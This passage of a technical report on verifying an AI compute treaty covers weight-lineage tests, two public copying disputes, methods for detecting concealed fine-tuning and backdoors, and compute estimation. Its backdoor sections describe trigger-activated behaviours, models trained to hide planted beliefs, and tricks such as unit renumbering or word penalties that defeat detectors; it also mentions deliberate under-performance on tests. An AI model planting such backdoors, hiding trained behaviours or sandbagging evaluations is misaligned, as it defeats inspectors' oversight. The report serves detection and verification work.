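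A formula fitted to pairs of known origin turns these into a probability of descent, and the tool reports one of eight verdicts, from "exact copy" to "no match". It names a parent only when the probability is 0.90 or higher. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports only that the models may belong to the same family. Bin Adil and Aamir chose these limits because they regard a false accusation as the worst error a lineage tool can make, but a treaty inspector also has to worry about missed violations.

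For each of 13 public models whose developers had documented the parent, the tool picked the correct parent from eight candidates. It flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs, although the highest scored 0.66. The paper describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty in these data, but 0.66 falls inside it. The true false-positive rate could still be almost 3%, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the pairs reuse the same few models.

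The chance of a false match also grows with the number of candidates. The tool's database holds 37 base models. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match, and the errors were independent, a model built from none of them would match at least one about 31% of the time. An examiner who searches the whole database must therefore set a stricter threshold than one who tests a single named parent.

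The tool also failed on a model whose developer had expanded a 32-layer parent to 48 layers. It reported the difference in layers but returned "no match", which an accused government would cite in its defense. "Not comparable" would be a better label in a treaty.

The tool's most unusual feature is that it can work out the proportions in which parent models were merged. Each merged weight is a fixed mixture of the parents' weights at the same position, so the samples are mixed in the same proportions. With half a million samples and only a few unknown proportions, the tool can solve for them. But the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base model and nearly identical to each other, so many different proportions fit almost equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore require the proportions to add up to one, which allows the tool to subtract the base model and fit only the changes from fine-tuning,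 which differ much more from parent to parent.

For Monarch-7B, a public merge whose author had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not classify the model as a merge, because the mixture removed only about 22% of the error left by the best single parent. The tool requires 30%, since a simple fine-tune can show an improvement of about 25% by chance. The result also depends on the list of candidate parents. When tested on a descendant of Monarch-7B with the true parent on the list, the tool attributed 100% of the model to that parent. Without the true parent, it spread the shares over more distant ancestors, with 44% going to one grandparent. If the inspected party leaves a secret model off the list, the examiner may get precise-looking proportions for the wrong set of parents.

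### Models that behave alike without sharing weights

A developer can also build on another model without using its weights. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the student starts from random weights, it learns some of the teacher's behaviour without inheriting its weights. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, students chose the same next token as their teacher 79% of the time, slightly more often than independent models did, but their lineage score was about 0.002, no higher than for unrelated models. Any test that compares weights will miss this kind of copying.

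Tests of behaviour alone cannot separate shared training data from shared descent. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and measured how much their 20 most likely next tokens overlapped. The average overlap was 0.22 between models with no documented relationship and 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their parents, but 0.48 between models that shared training data and no weights. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the last two averages were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. Each of them rests on only three pairs of models.

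Some models inherit their weights from one model and learn from the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller versions of its R1 model by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, so their weights descend from Qwen or Llama, but much of their behaviour comes from R1. When Wu and colleagues used behaviour to look for the parents of five such models, the true parent was always among the top two candidates but came first only once. An examiner should therefore report weight ancestry and similarity of behaviour as separate findings, and the treaty has to specify whether a teacher's training compute counts towards its student's total. Detecting that a model learned from another's outputs requires tests of the training data, which are covered later in this report.

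### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In two public disputes, someone announced a similarity score before establishing what scores are normal. On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model that it presented as its own work. A few days later a little-known group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model by its competitor Alibaba, by converting Qwen to a mixture-of-experts design and training it further.

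*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) used the layer-by-layer spread of the weights as evidence, which modelDNA later adopted as one of its four signals. The paper computed the standard deviation of four attention matrices in each layer and drew a curve through the layers for each type of matrix. It then rescaled the curves to the same average and spread, and computed the correlation between the two models for each type. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973, with an average of 0.927. In a comparison of 12 models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

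The comparisons made the Pangu figure of 0.927 more informative than it would have been alone. Yoon and colleagues also showed that documented descendants, including an earlier Qwen model that its developer had converted to mixture-of-experts, had curves close to their parents'. But the method reduces billions of weights to a few dozen points per curve, and unrelated models correlate substantially. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, so the Pangu figure was only slightly above what models from one developer can show. Twelve models, most of them from a few families, are also too few to estimate how often independent models would reach 0.927. Developers who follow similar published recipes might get similar curves, and nobody had tested how similar.

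Part of the argument was also circular. Huawei had reported training Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and Yoon and colleagues took the match as proof that the fingerprint survives that much training, which follows only if Pangu descends from Qwen. They noticed that the two models use different tokenizers and guessed that Huawei had reset part of the vocabulary to random numbers, but offered no test of this.

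Huawei's research division denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was not based on further training of another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), a Reuters report. Zhang (2025) reported that critics had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei acknowledged that the code for some basic components drew on open-source projects, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Shared code is a reason to look more closely, but companies can lawfully reuse open-source code and still train their own weights.

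The analysis then disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site where HonestAGI had posted it, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis. Neither side has proved its case. The score of 0.927 is some evidence for the accusation, but nobody can say how strong it is without a false-positive rate.

### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

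The other dispute ended quickly, and it shows that a high similarity score can be no evidence that one model was built from another. Solar Open 100B, a Korean model with 102 billion weights, was the first result of a government programme to develop independent AI models. Its developer, Upstage, said it had built the model from scratch, according to Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source*. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Solar derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He pointed to a cosine similarity of 96.8% between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, KoreaTechDesk reported.

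LayerNorm weights are the scale factors mentioned above, and these models have 4,096 of them for each normalisation step. Nearly all are positive, which is enough to produce a high cosine similarity. For example, two long, unrelated lists of numbers that average 1 and vary around that average by about 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96, very close to the figure in the accusation. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them, as in the centred signatures, corrects for this.

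The company behind the accusation later did exactly this. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the original claim as 0.99, recomputed the scores and added two control models, one with a known parent and one with an independent origin:

| Pair | Raw cosine | After subtracting the averages |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air (the accusation) | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, its documented fine-tune | 1.00 | 1.00 |
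| Solar Open and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Microsoft's model has no known connection to Solar or GLM, but it had a higher raw score with each of them than they had with each other. Independent models routinely reach a raw cosine of 0.95, so that score is uninformative. Layers in different positions of Solar and GLM also matched almost as well (0.94) as layers in the same position (0.95). If one model had been copied from the other, the corresponding layers should stand out.

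Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, defended the model at a verification meeting in Seoul. He also rejected a claim that the company had taken another model's source code and manipulated the licence. According to Digital Today, he said Upstage had used parts of an open-source codebase to make Solar easier for developers to run, and had since corrected the wording of the licence notice. Within days, the science minister and a presidential adviser welcomed the end of the dispute, Asia Business Daily reported in *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*.

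Sionic AI's corrected result removes the evidence for the accusation and counts against Upstage's model being a light fine-tune of GLM, since a real fine-tune scored 1.00 on the same measure. It does not prove that Upstage started from random weights. The LayerNorm weights in the comparison are less than 0.0002% of the model, nobody has shown what longer retraining does to them, and Sionic AI concludes that they cannot settle the question. To prove that it started from random weights, Upstage would need records from early in the training run, when the weights were still close to random.

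## Finding concealed fine-tuning

If the ancestry tests have identified the parent of the hypothetical deposit, or if the treaty made the government lodge the checkpoint from the end of pretraining, the examiner can compare earlier and later weights for the same design to investigate what the developer did in between. A finding of concealed fine-tuning requires showing that the weights changed, how much training caused the change, and what the training was for. The change is easy to establish, but the amount of training is hard to estimate. Several published methods can recover the purpose, though researchers have tested them mostly on small models that they altered deliberately.

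Concealed training can take very little compute. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted a hidden behaviour in a 4-billion-weight model with three passes over 2,400 examples of at most 512 tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the same training would take about 10^19 FLOP on the deposited model's 500 billion weights, a thousandth of the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

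### Whether the weights changed

The examiner subtracts each weight in the parent from the corresponding weight in the deposit. If both files use the same number format and every difference is zero, the deposit has had no further training. Otherwise the files differ, but training is only one possible cause. Quantisation, for example, changes most weights slightly, and the examiner can check for it by repeating the conversion.

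Renumbering a layer's internal units could also conceal fine-tuning, because it makes almost every difference from the original weights large. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) point out in *Watch the Weights* that the size of the differences would reveal this trick. After light fine-tuning, each unit should still resemble its original, so the examiner could probably match the units before subtracting one set of weights from the other.

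Subtraction also works only if the parent checkpoint predates the secret training. If the inspected party supplies the parent, it can choose one saved after that training, which will then not show up in the difference. The examiner therefore needs a parent that the party could not have swapped, such as a public model or a checkpoint whose hash the party registered when it was saved.

### How much training took place

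The size of the difference is a poor measure of the amount of training. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the learning rate, which the developer chooses. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted one of their hidden behaviours with each of two published recipes, whose peak learning rates were 2 × 10^-4 and 10^-5. If nothing else differed, 100 steps at the higher rate would move the weights about as far as 2,000 steps at the lower one. Successive steps can also cancel out, so a long run may end close to where it started.

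None of the methods below estimates how many examples or operations produced a change. The examiner could make a rough estimate by fine-tuning the parent on known amounts of data under several recipes and comparing the results with the deposit. The estimate would be a wide range, because the examiner has to guess the inspected party's recipe.

The lineage test might separate light retraining from very heavy retraining, as Code Llama's low score suggests. A low score supports a claim of heavy retraining, but it can't show whether the total exceeded the draft treaty's ceiling for post-training.

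### The main directions of the difference

The difference between the two files also contains clues to the purpose of the training. Multiplying a layer's input by the difference matrix gives what the fine-tuning added to the layer's output. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the matrix into a sum of pieces ranked by strength, each of which responds to one input pattern and adds one direction to the output.

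In an invented example, the parent's matrix has the rows (1.200, −0.500) and (0.300, 0.900), and the deposited model's has the rows (1.464, −0.352) and (0.602, 1.164). The difference has the rows (0.264, 0.148) and (0.302, 0.264). All four entries are of similar size, so no pattern is visible, but the decomposition finds one:

| Piece | Strength (singular value) | Input pattern | Direction added to the output |
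|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.50 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Minor | 0.05 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |

The fine-tuned layer adds (0.30, 0.40) to the parent's output when the input is (0.8, 0.6), but only (0.04, −0.03), a tenth as much, when the input is (0.6, −0.8). Nearly all of the change therefore occurs for one kind of input.

When fine-tuning examples have something in common, the resulting change to the weights tends to contain a few strong pieces. Zhong and Raghunathan show that if a developer trains a matrix to respond differently to a single input, the whole change consists of one piece, however many steps the training takes. Training on hundreds of examples that contain the same secret phrase comes close to this case.

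The method takes the two matrices in each layer that write to the list of numbers the model passes from layer to layer, and keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each. It then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the numbers passed between layers, called activations. A later input raises an alarm if its similarity falls outside any one of these ranges.

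The ranking argument from the lineage test shows that, with t directions and n ordinary conversations, the chance of a false alarm on the next ordinary conversation is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit is 4%.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. These models refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested it on models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. For these models, the method should flag questions on that subject.

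| Test model | Relevant conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor added with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices (5 models) | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor added by training all weights (3 trigger types) | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor added by poisoning human feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
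| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's text reports 93% to 100% for the backdoored models, but that range excludes the LoRA model, at 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to trigger words such as "OpenAI" that also occur in ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with unusual trigger words, the method flagged 53% of prompts before the model began its answer, up from 27%, but only 70% once the answer was complete.

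The detection rate also doesn't show how much training a model received. For two of the three trigger types in the fully trained models, the method caught every triggered prompt both after 100 steps of four examples each and after 500 steps.

The researchers or their colleagues had deliberately altered every model in the table. The false-positive rates measure how often innocent conversations with an altered model were flagged. They do not show how often an innocently fine-tuned model would look suspicious, which is the error rate needed for a treaty.

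An examiner who doesn't know the trigger may also never type it. They can instead run a very large and varied set of conversations and read the ones with the most extreme values. Zhong and Raghunathan did this with a million conversations on three public chat models that nobody had altered for research, and had another AI model summarise what the extreme conversations for each direction had in common. In Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method can therefore reveal something about ordinary commercial fine-tuning, but it would still miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of the conversations.

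### Without a parent to subtract

If there is no parent, the examiner can apply the decomposition to the deposited weights themselves. Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method both ways on five models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning human feedback. With the parent, it flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each model, with a false-positive rate below 2%. Without the parent, the false-positive rate was about 10%, and the method flagged all the triggered answers in two models, 45% and 43% in two others, and 7% in the fifth, which is worse than flagging at random.

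A single flag had a likelihood ratio of at least 49 when the parent model was available, and between about 0.8 and 10 when it was not. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that leftover noise from the random starting weights obscures the signal.

The government in the hypothetical case could put the examiner in this position by depositing only the final file and declaring that it trained the model from random weights. This is a good reason for a treaty to require at least one checkpoint from the end of pretraining.

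### Reading the purpose from activations and output scores

Two other methods run the parent and the suspect on the same text and compare their computations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, the activation difference lens. It runs both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, records their middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each passage, and averages the differences.

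The passages have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference in activations still points towards the subject of the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues list the words that this difference makes more probable. They also add an enlarged copy of it to the suspect model's activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards the training material. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Its list began with words like "culinary", and when they asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the added difference made it start writing about a cake-baking method.

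The lens was tested on 33 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on invented facts, six on harmful advice, six to hide a word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats. An AI agent given the lens readings was more than twice as successful at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as successful at identifying specific details.

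All 33 models were narrowly trained, and Minder and colleagues warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader fine-tuning. The researchers suspect the trace is a side effect of training on examples that all share one subject. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, although in some cases the model then learned less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

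*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two models' output scores and doesn't need their internals. It lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary passages, then combines the lists into a single ranking by counting how often each token appears. A short list of words is easier to let out of a secure room than a file of activations.

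Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation difference lens on a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on the cake-baking facts. This held at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part cake baking. They also tested Diff Mining on a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what AI scoring systems prefer, and then trained to hide them. The words near the top of its list related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the beliefs was that scoring systems favour recipes containing chocolate.

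This is a harder test than the narrow models were, but Kocher and colleagues matched the words to a list of beliefs they already had. An examiner without that list would see "chocolate", "iron" and "math" and would not know how to interpret them. The top words also depend on the text the examiner uses. With multilingual passages, they included many colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

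Diff Mining also works on at least one model that nobody altered for a detection test. DeepSeek trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on the reasoning of its R1 model, and Diff Mining's top words for it included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Alright". These words reveal a style of training, but not which problems the model was trained on.

### The methods on the same backdoored models

Researchers had tested these methods on different models and scored them in different ways, so nobody could say which worked best. In November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues compared them on five backdoors in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model repeat a hateful sentence, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests and one made it criticise Elon Musk. A rare string or word triggered three of the backdoors, and the topic of the prompt triggered the other two.

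They converted the main directions of the weight difference straight into lists of words instead of using the alarm from *Watch the Weights*. The conversion requires neither the trigger nor a stream of conversations. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour, out of 72,558 words. A direction in an early layer passes through many later layers before it affects the output, so they also tried multiplying it by a matrix that estimates the later layers' effect. The table below shows the results for the whale backdoor with a string as its trigger, and labels this second version "adjusted".

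| Method | Original backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words on ordinary prompts | Internal units renumbered | Only input-side matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weight difference, adjusted | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activation difference lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activation difference lens, adjusted | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

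The adjusted weight difference was the strongest method overall, ranking a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings included two ways of training the harmful-compliance backdoor and an added version of every model that avoided telltale words on ordinary prompts.

However, the last two columns show two ways to defeat it. Renumbering the units fills the difference with noise. Training only the matrices that read a layer's input doesn't change the matrices that the method examines. The activation and output methods still work against both tricks, but they fail when the developer penalises the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. The developer has to guess which words the examiner will look for, though, and other telltale words might still show up. An examiner should therefore run both kinds of method. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested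 the tricks one at a time, but a government could combine them.

These results also come from one model family, one size and one training run per backdoor. The score needs a target word chosen in advance, which an examiner wouldn't have.

They also looked for the trigger by checking which words best matched the changes to the input-side matrices. The trigger ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors. For the other two, words from the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", ranked first. But the trigger also ranked high in a comparison model that had seen it during training and learned to ignore it. The ranking therefore shows which words the fine-tuning data contained. To test whether one is a trigger, the examiner has to add it to ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

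### Diluted training, heavy retraining and innocent changes

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five models, each with the hidden behaviour in 20% to 50% of its training examples. A government could use a smaller share by hiding a few thousand examples in a large, legitimate round of fine-tuning. The main directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training.

Zhong and Raghunathan examined OLMo, a public chat model whose fine-tuning data is also public, so they could compare the data with the directions they found. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning examples concerned politics, but none of the directions did. If a subject with that large a share of the data can leave no visible direction, finding nothing suspicious in a heavily fine-tuned model is close to uninformative.

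More frequent checkpoints would make concealed fine-tuning easier to find. If the deposit contains a checkpoint from every stage of post-training, the examiner can subtract neighbouring ones, and each difference will include less legitimate training that could mask a secret stage. The party must have committed to the checkpoints as it made them, or it could alter them later to spread the secret training across all the stages.

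Innocent fine-tuning can also look suspicious. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. With four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high for the control. The exception was the backdoor that switched off refusals. Both the backdoored model and its control had been trained on refusals, and in the LoRA version words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked as high for the control as for the backdoor. The rankings were evidence that fine-tuning had affected refusals, which is true of almost every commercial chat model. Kocher and colleagues found that mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning often pushed pornographic words up the Diff Mining list, though nobody had tried to teach the model such content.

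An examiner could build similar controls by fine-tuning the parent on the data and settings that the party declared. If the same words and directions appear in the controls, the declared training explains them. A subject that appears only in the deposit supports the accusation, and the examiner can use the same ranking argument to measure how strong that evidence is. If the examiner trains 19 controls with different random orderings of the data, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that honest training would make the subject more prominent in the deposit than in all of them. That figure assumes the declared settings are complete, because an undeclared but harmless change to the training could also make the deposit differ from the controls.

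## Estimating training compute from the weights

Studying the fine-tuning can show what the later training was for, but the dispute is over the total amount of training. The government declared 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the rival's imagery points to about 2.4 × 10^24, over the ceiling of 10^24. A model's training compute depends mainly on how many weights it uses for each token and how many tokens the developer ran through it. The examiner can count the weights exactly, but the final weights contain no record of the number of tokens, and every published way of inferring it leaves a wide margin of error.

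### What the examiner can count

A weights file lists the shape of every block of weights, so an examiner can count the weights by multiplying each block's dimensions and adding the results. In a dense model, every token uses every weight, so this total is also the number of active weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, the active weights are those that all tokens share plus those in the few alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, that each token passes through.

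Suppose the deposit has 5 billion shared weights and 495 billion in experts, with 256 experts in each layer and 8 used per token. Each token then uses 5 + 495 × 8/256, or about 20 billion weights, which is 4% of the total. The examiner can count the experts from the file, but the number used per token is a configuration setting that the inspected party supplies. Changing the 8 to a 4 would lower the estimated compute by more than a third. It would also change the model's outputs, so replaying recorded answers should reveal the false setting.

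The size of the weights file does not indicate how many tokens the developer trained on, because the file is one terabyte whether the developer used a billion tokens or 10 trillion. The optimizer state, if the deposit includes it, normally contains a count of training steps, but a party could overwrite that count in seconds.

### The formula and the ceiling

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives the usual approximation for a language model, which amounts to:

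FLOP = 6 × active weights × tokens

Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token. Running the network forwards takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four. If the developer trains on a token twice, it counts twice.

| Model | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
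| Dense, 70 billion weights | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 59% |
| Dense, 70 billion weights | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Dense, 70 billion weights | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 630% |
| Dense, 91 billion weights | 1.8 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Dense, 500 billion weights | 0.33 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Deposit, 20 billion active weights (as declared) | 6.7 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 80% |
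| Deposit, 20 billion active weights (as alleged) | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 240% |

The 91-billion-weight model in the table follows a 2022 rule of thumb that developers get the best model from a fixed amount of compute by training on about 20 tokens per weight. Under this rule, a model with N weights takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations to train, which reaches 10^24 when N is about 91 billion. Developers don't have to follow the rule, and many train on far more tokens because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The 70-billion-weight model is lawful if trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and takes about six times the ceiling if trained on 15 trillion, but its file has the same size and layout in both cases.

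Size can still be useful evidence at the extremes. If the deposit were dense, it would reach the ceiling after 333 billion tokens, less than one token per weight, and the government would have to explain how it got a good model out of so little text. A very small model, on the other hand, is hard to train past the ceiling. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a total of 36 trillion training tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. With that many tokens, a model reaches the ceiling at about 4.6 billion active weights. A smaller model would need even more text, or repeated passes over the same text. The hypothetical deposit is at neither extreme, since 6.7 trillion and 20 trillion tokens are both believable.

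The formula is also only approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), a study of the emissions from training thousands of public models, reports that the multiplier typically falls between 5 and 8. With a multiplier of 8, the estimate for the same 6.7 trillion tokens would be about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, and the declared run would be a violation. Epoch AI notes that some sources count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would halve the total. A treaty therefore has to specify the counting rules as well as the ceiling, or a government could choose whichever rule keeps it under the ceiling.

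### Inferring the tokens from performance

When developers train a family of models with the same methods and increasing amounts of compute, the models' errors in predicting text decrease along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) rely on scaling laws to argue that compute is a good first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, though an imperfect proxy for risk. An examiner would use the relationship in reverse, measuring how good the deposited model is and estimating how much compute it would normally take to train one that good.

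Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores for models whose developers disclose little. It collects scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) for models with known training compute, and fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using an S shape. It then finds the point on each curve that matches the score of the model in question and reads off the compute. To check the method, it leaves out some of the scores and sees whether the results still hold.

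In an invented example, models score 50% on a test at 10^24 FLOP, and ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by seven. If the deposited model scores 60%, the curve gives about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If that score could be off by five points either way, the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 2.1 × 10^24. Near the top of the curve, a two-point difference nearly doubles the estimate, from 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 95% to 6.1 × 10^25 at 97%. The test therefore has to be hard enough that the model gets many answers wrong.

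The estimate also assumes that the government trained about as efficiently as the developers of the comparison models. If its methods needed only half as much compute for the same score, its 60% score would correspond to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount it declared. Epoch AI deals with this by comparing only models of similar efficiency. For leading models of 2024, for example, it used only those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. An examiner would not know whether a secret program met such a standard.

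Models are often tested on different benchmarks, which makes it harder to build the curves. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for putting scores from many benchmarks on one scale. The method doesn't assume any relationship between compute and performance, so an examiner could use it to measure the deposited model's performance but would still need separate evidence to estimate training FLOP from the result. That evidence should come only from models whose compute is known independently of their scores. Epoch AI warns researchers not to use its score-based compute estimates to study how compute affects scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

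Epoch AI labels the compute estimates in its database by confidence. It is 90% confident that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "Likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one. Epoch's guide gives no separate range for estimates from benchmark scores. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of training, is labeled Speculative.

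Wang and colleagues report narrower errors, but they estimated carbon emissions, which also depend on the chips and the electricity supply. They treated most of the information about some models as missing, to mimic models that disclose little beyond their size, and 90% of the resulting estimates were within about a factor of two. This suggests that size is a decent guide to training effort among popular open models, whose developers follow similar recipes and have no reason to mislead anyone about it. Compared with emissions that developers had disclosed, only 74% of the estimates were within a factor of two and 82% within a factor of three, even after the most extreme cases were dropped.

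### Why a lawful model can look too large

The most common reason is progress in training methods. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, an Epoch AI analysis, Denain (2025) found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 outperformed older ones trained with the same compute. Curves fitted to older models would therefore overestimate a newer model's compute. The analysis also had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, for which Epoch AI had no compute estimate, so the comparison set is weakest for the most capable models. An accused government can always say that its engineers found a better method. The examiner can test that claim only if the government reveals the method, which may be one of the secrets it most wants to protect.

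Post-training can have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining can raise a model's abilities as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. A model trained with the declared 8 × 10^23 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and appear to exceed the ceiling several times over. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error form of post-training, also teaches models to reason at length before they answer. Their scores then depend partly on how much they may write during the test, so the examiner has to set the same length limit for the deposit and the comparison models.

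Distillation further weakens the link between score and compute, because a small student can acquire abilities that took its teacher a far larger training run to develop. *Scale or Reason?*, by Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), measured how much the choice of training examples matters. A 235-billion-weight Qwen model answered the same prompts twice, once with reasoning written out and once without. The researchers trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion weights on one set of answers or the other. On maths questions with open-ended answers, a 3-billion-weight student trained on the reasoning scored 55.4%, slightly better than a 14-billion-weight student trained on the plain answers.

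The reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain ones, so training on them took more compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 3-billion-weight reasoning student took five times the training compute of a 7-billion-weight plain student to reach similar accuracy. On open-ended maths, a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning student took 1.6 times as much as the 7-billion-weight plain student. These students all came from one model family and learned from one teacher, so the spread among models from different developers is probably larger.

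Synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote, poses the same problem on a larger scale. Generating a trillion tokens with a model of 100 billion active weights takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, since only the forward pass is needed. That is a fifth of the ceiling, and the weights of the model trained on the text do not show how much compute was used to generate it. A recital in the European Union's AI Act suggests that developers should count the generation of synthetic data towards a model's training compute. If a treaty does not count it, a government could lawfully shift much of its compute from training to generating better training text.

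Inherited weights can also lead to a false accusation. Suppose a government spends 5 × 10^22 FLOP on further training of a public model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The result will perform like a model trained with far more compute than the ceiling, although the draft treaty would allow the new run as post-training if the government reported it and the public model is older than the treaty. Epoch AI's totals include the compute of any pretrained model that a developer built on, so the examiner can't compare them directly with a treaty total that leaves it out. The examiner should therefore test the weights' ancestry before estimating compute from performance.

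### Why a violation can look lawful

A model's performance can also understate the compute a government used to train it. Most obviously, the government could make the model under-perform on the examiner's tests, which the examiner would need other methods to detect. Inefficient training can also do this by accident. A team that chooses its data or settings badly may use 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model no better than one a competent rival trained with 8 × 10^23, and it would still have broken the treaty.

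The draft treaty also counts large searches over training settings, which may contribute little to the final model's performance. Wang and colleagues exclude repeated experiments and trial runs from their estimates because developers often do not disclose them. An estimate from one model's weights or scores has to exclude them too, so at best it covers the run that produced the model.

Reinforcement learning uses compute that the formula leaves out. The model generates several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per active weight. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, each token used in training takes about 4 × 2 + 6 = 14 operations per active weight. Even an examiner who knew the number of training tokens would miss more than half of the compute by using the normal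 multiplier of 6.

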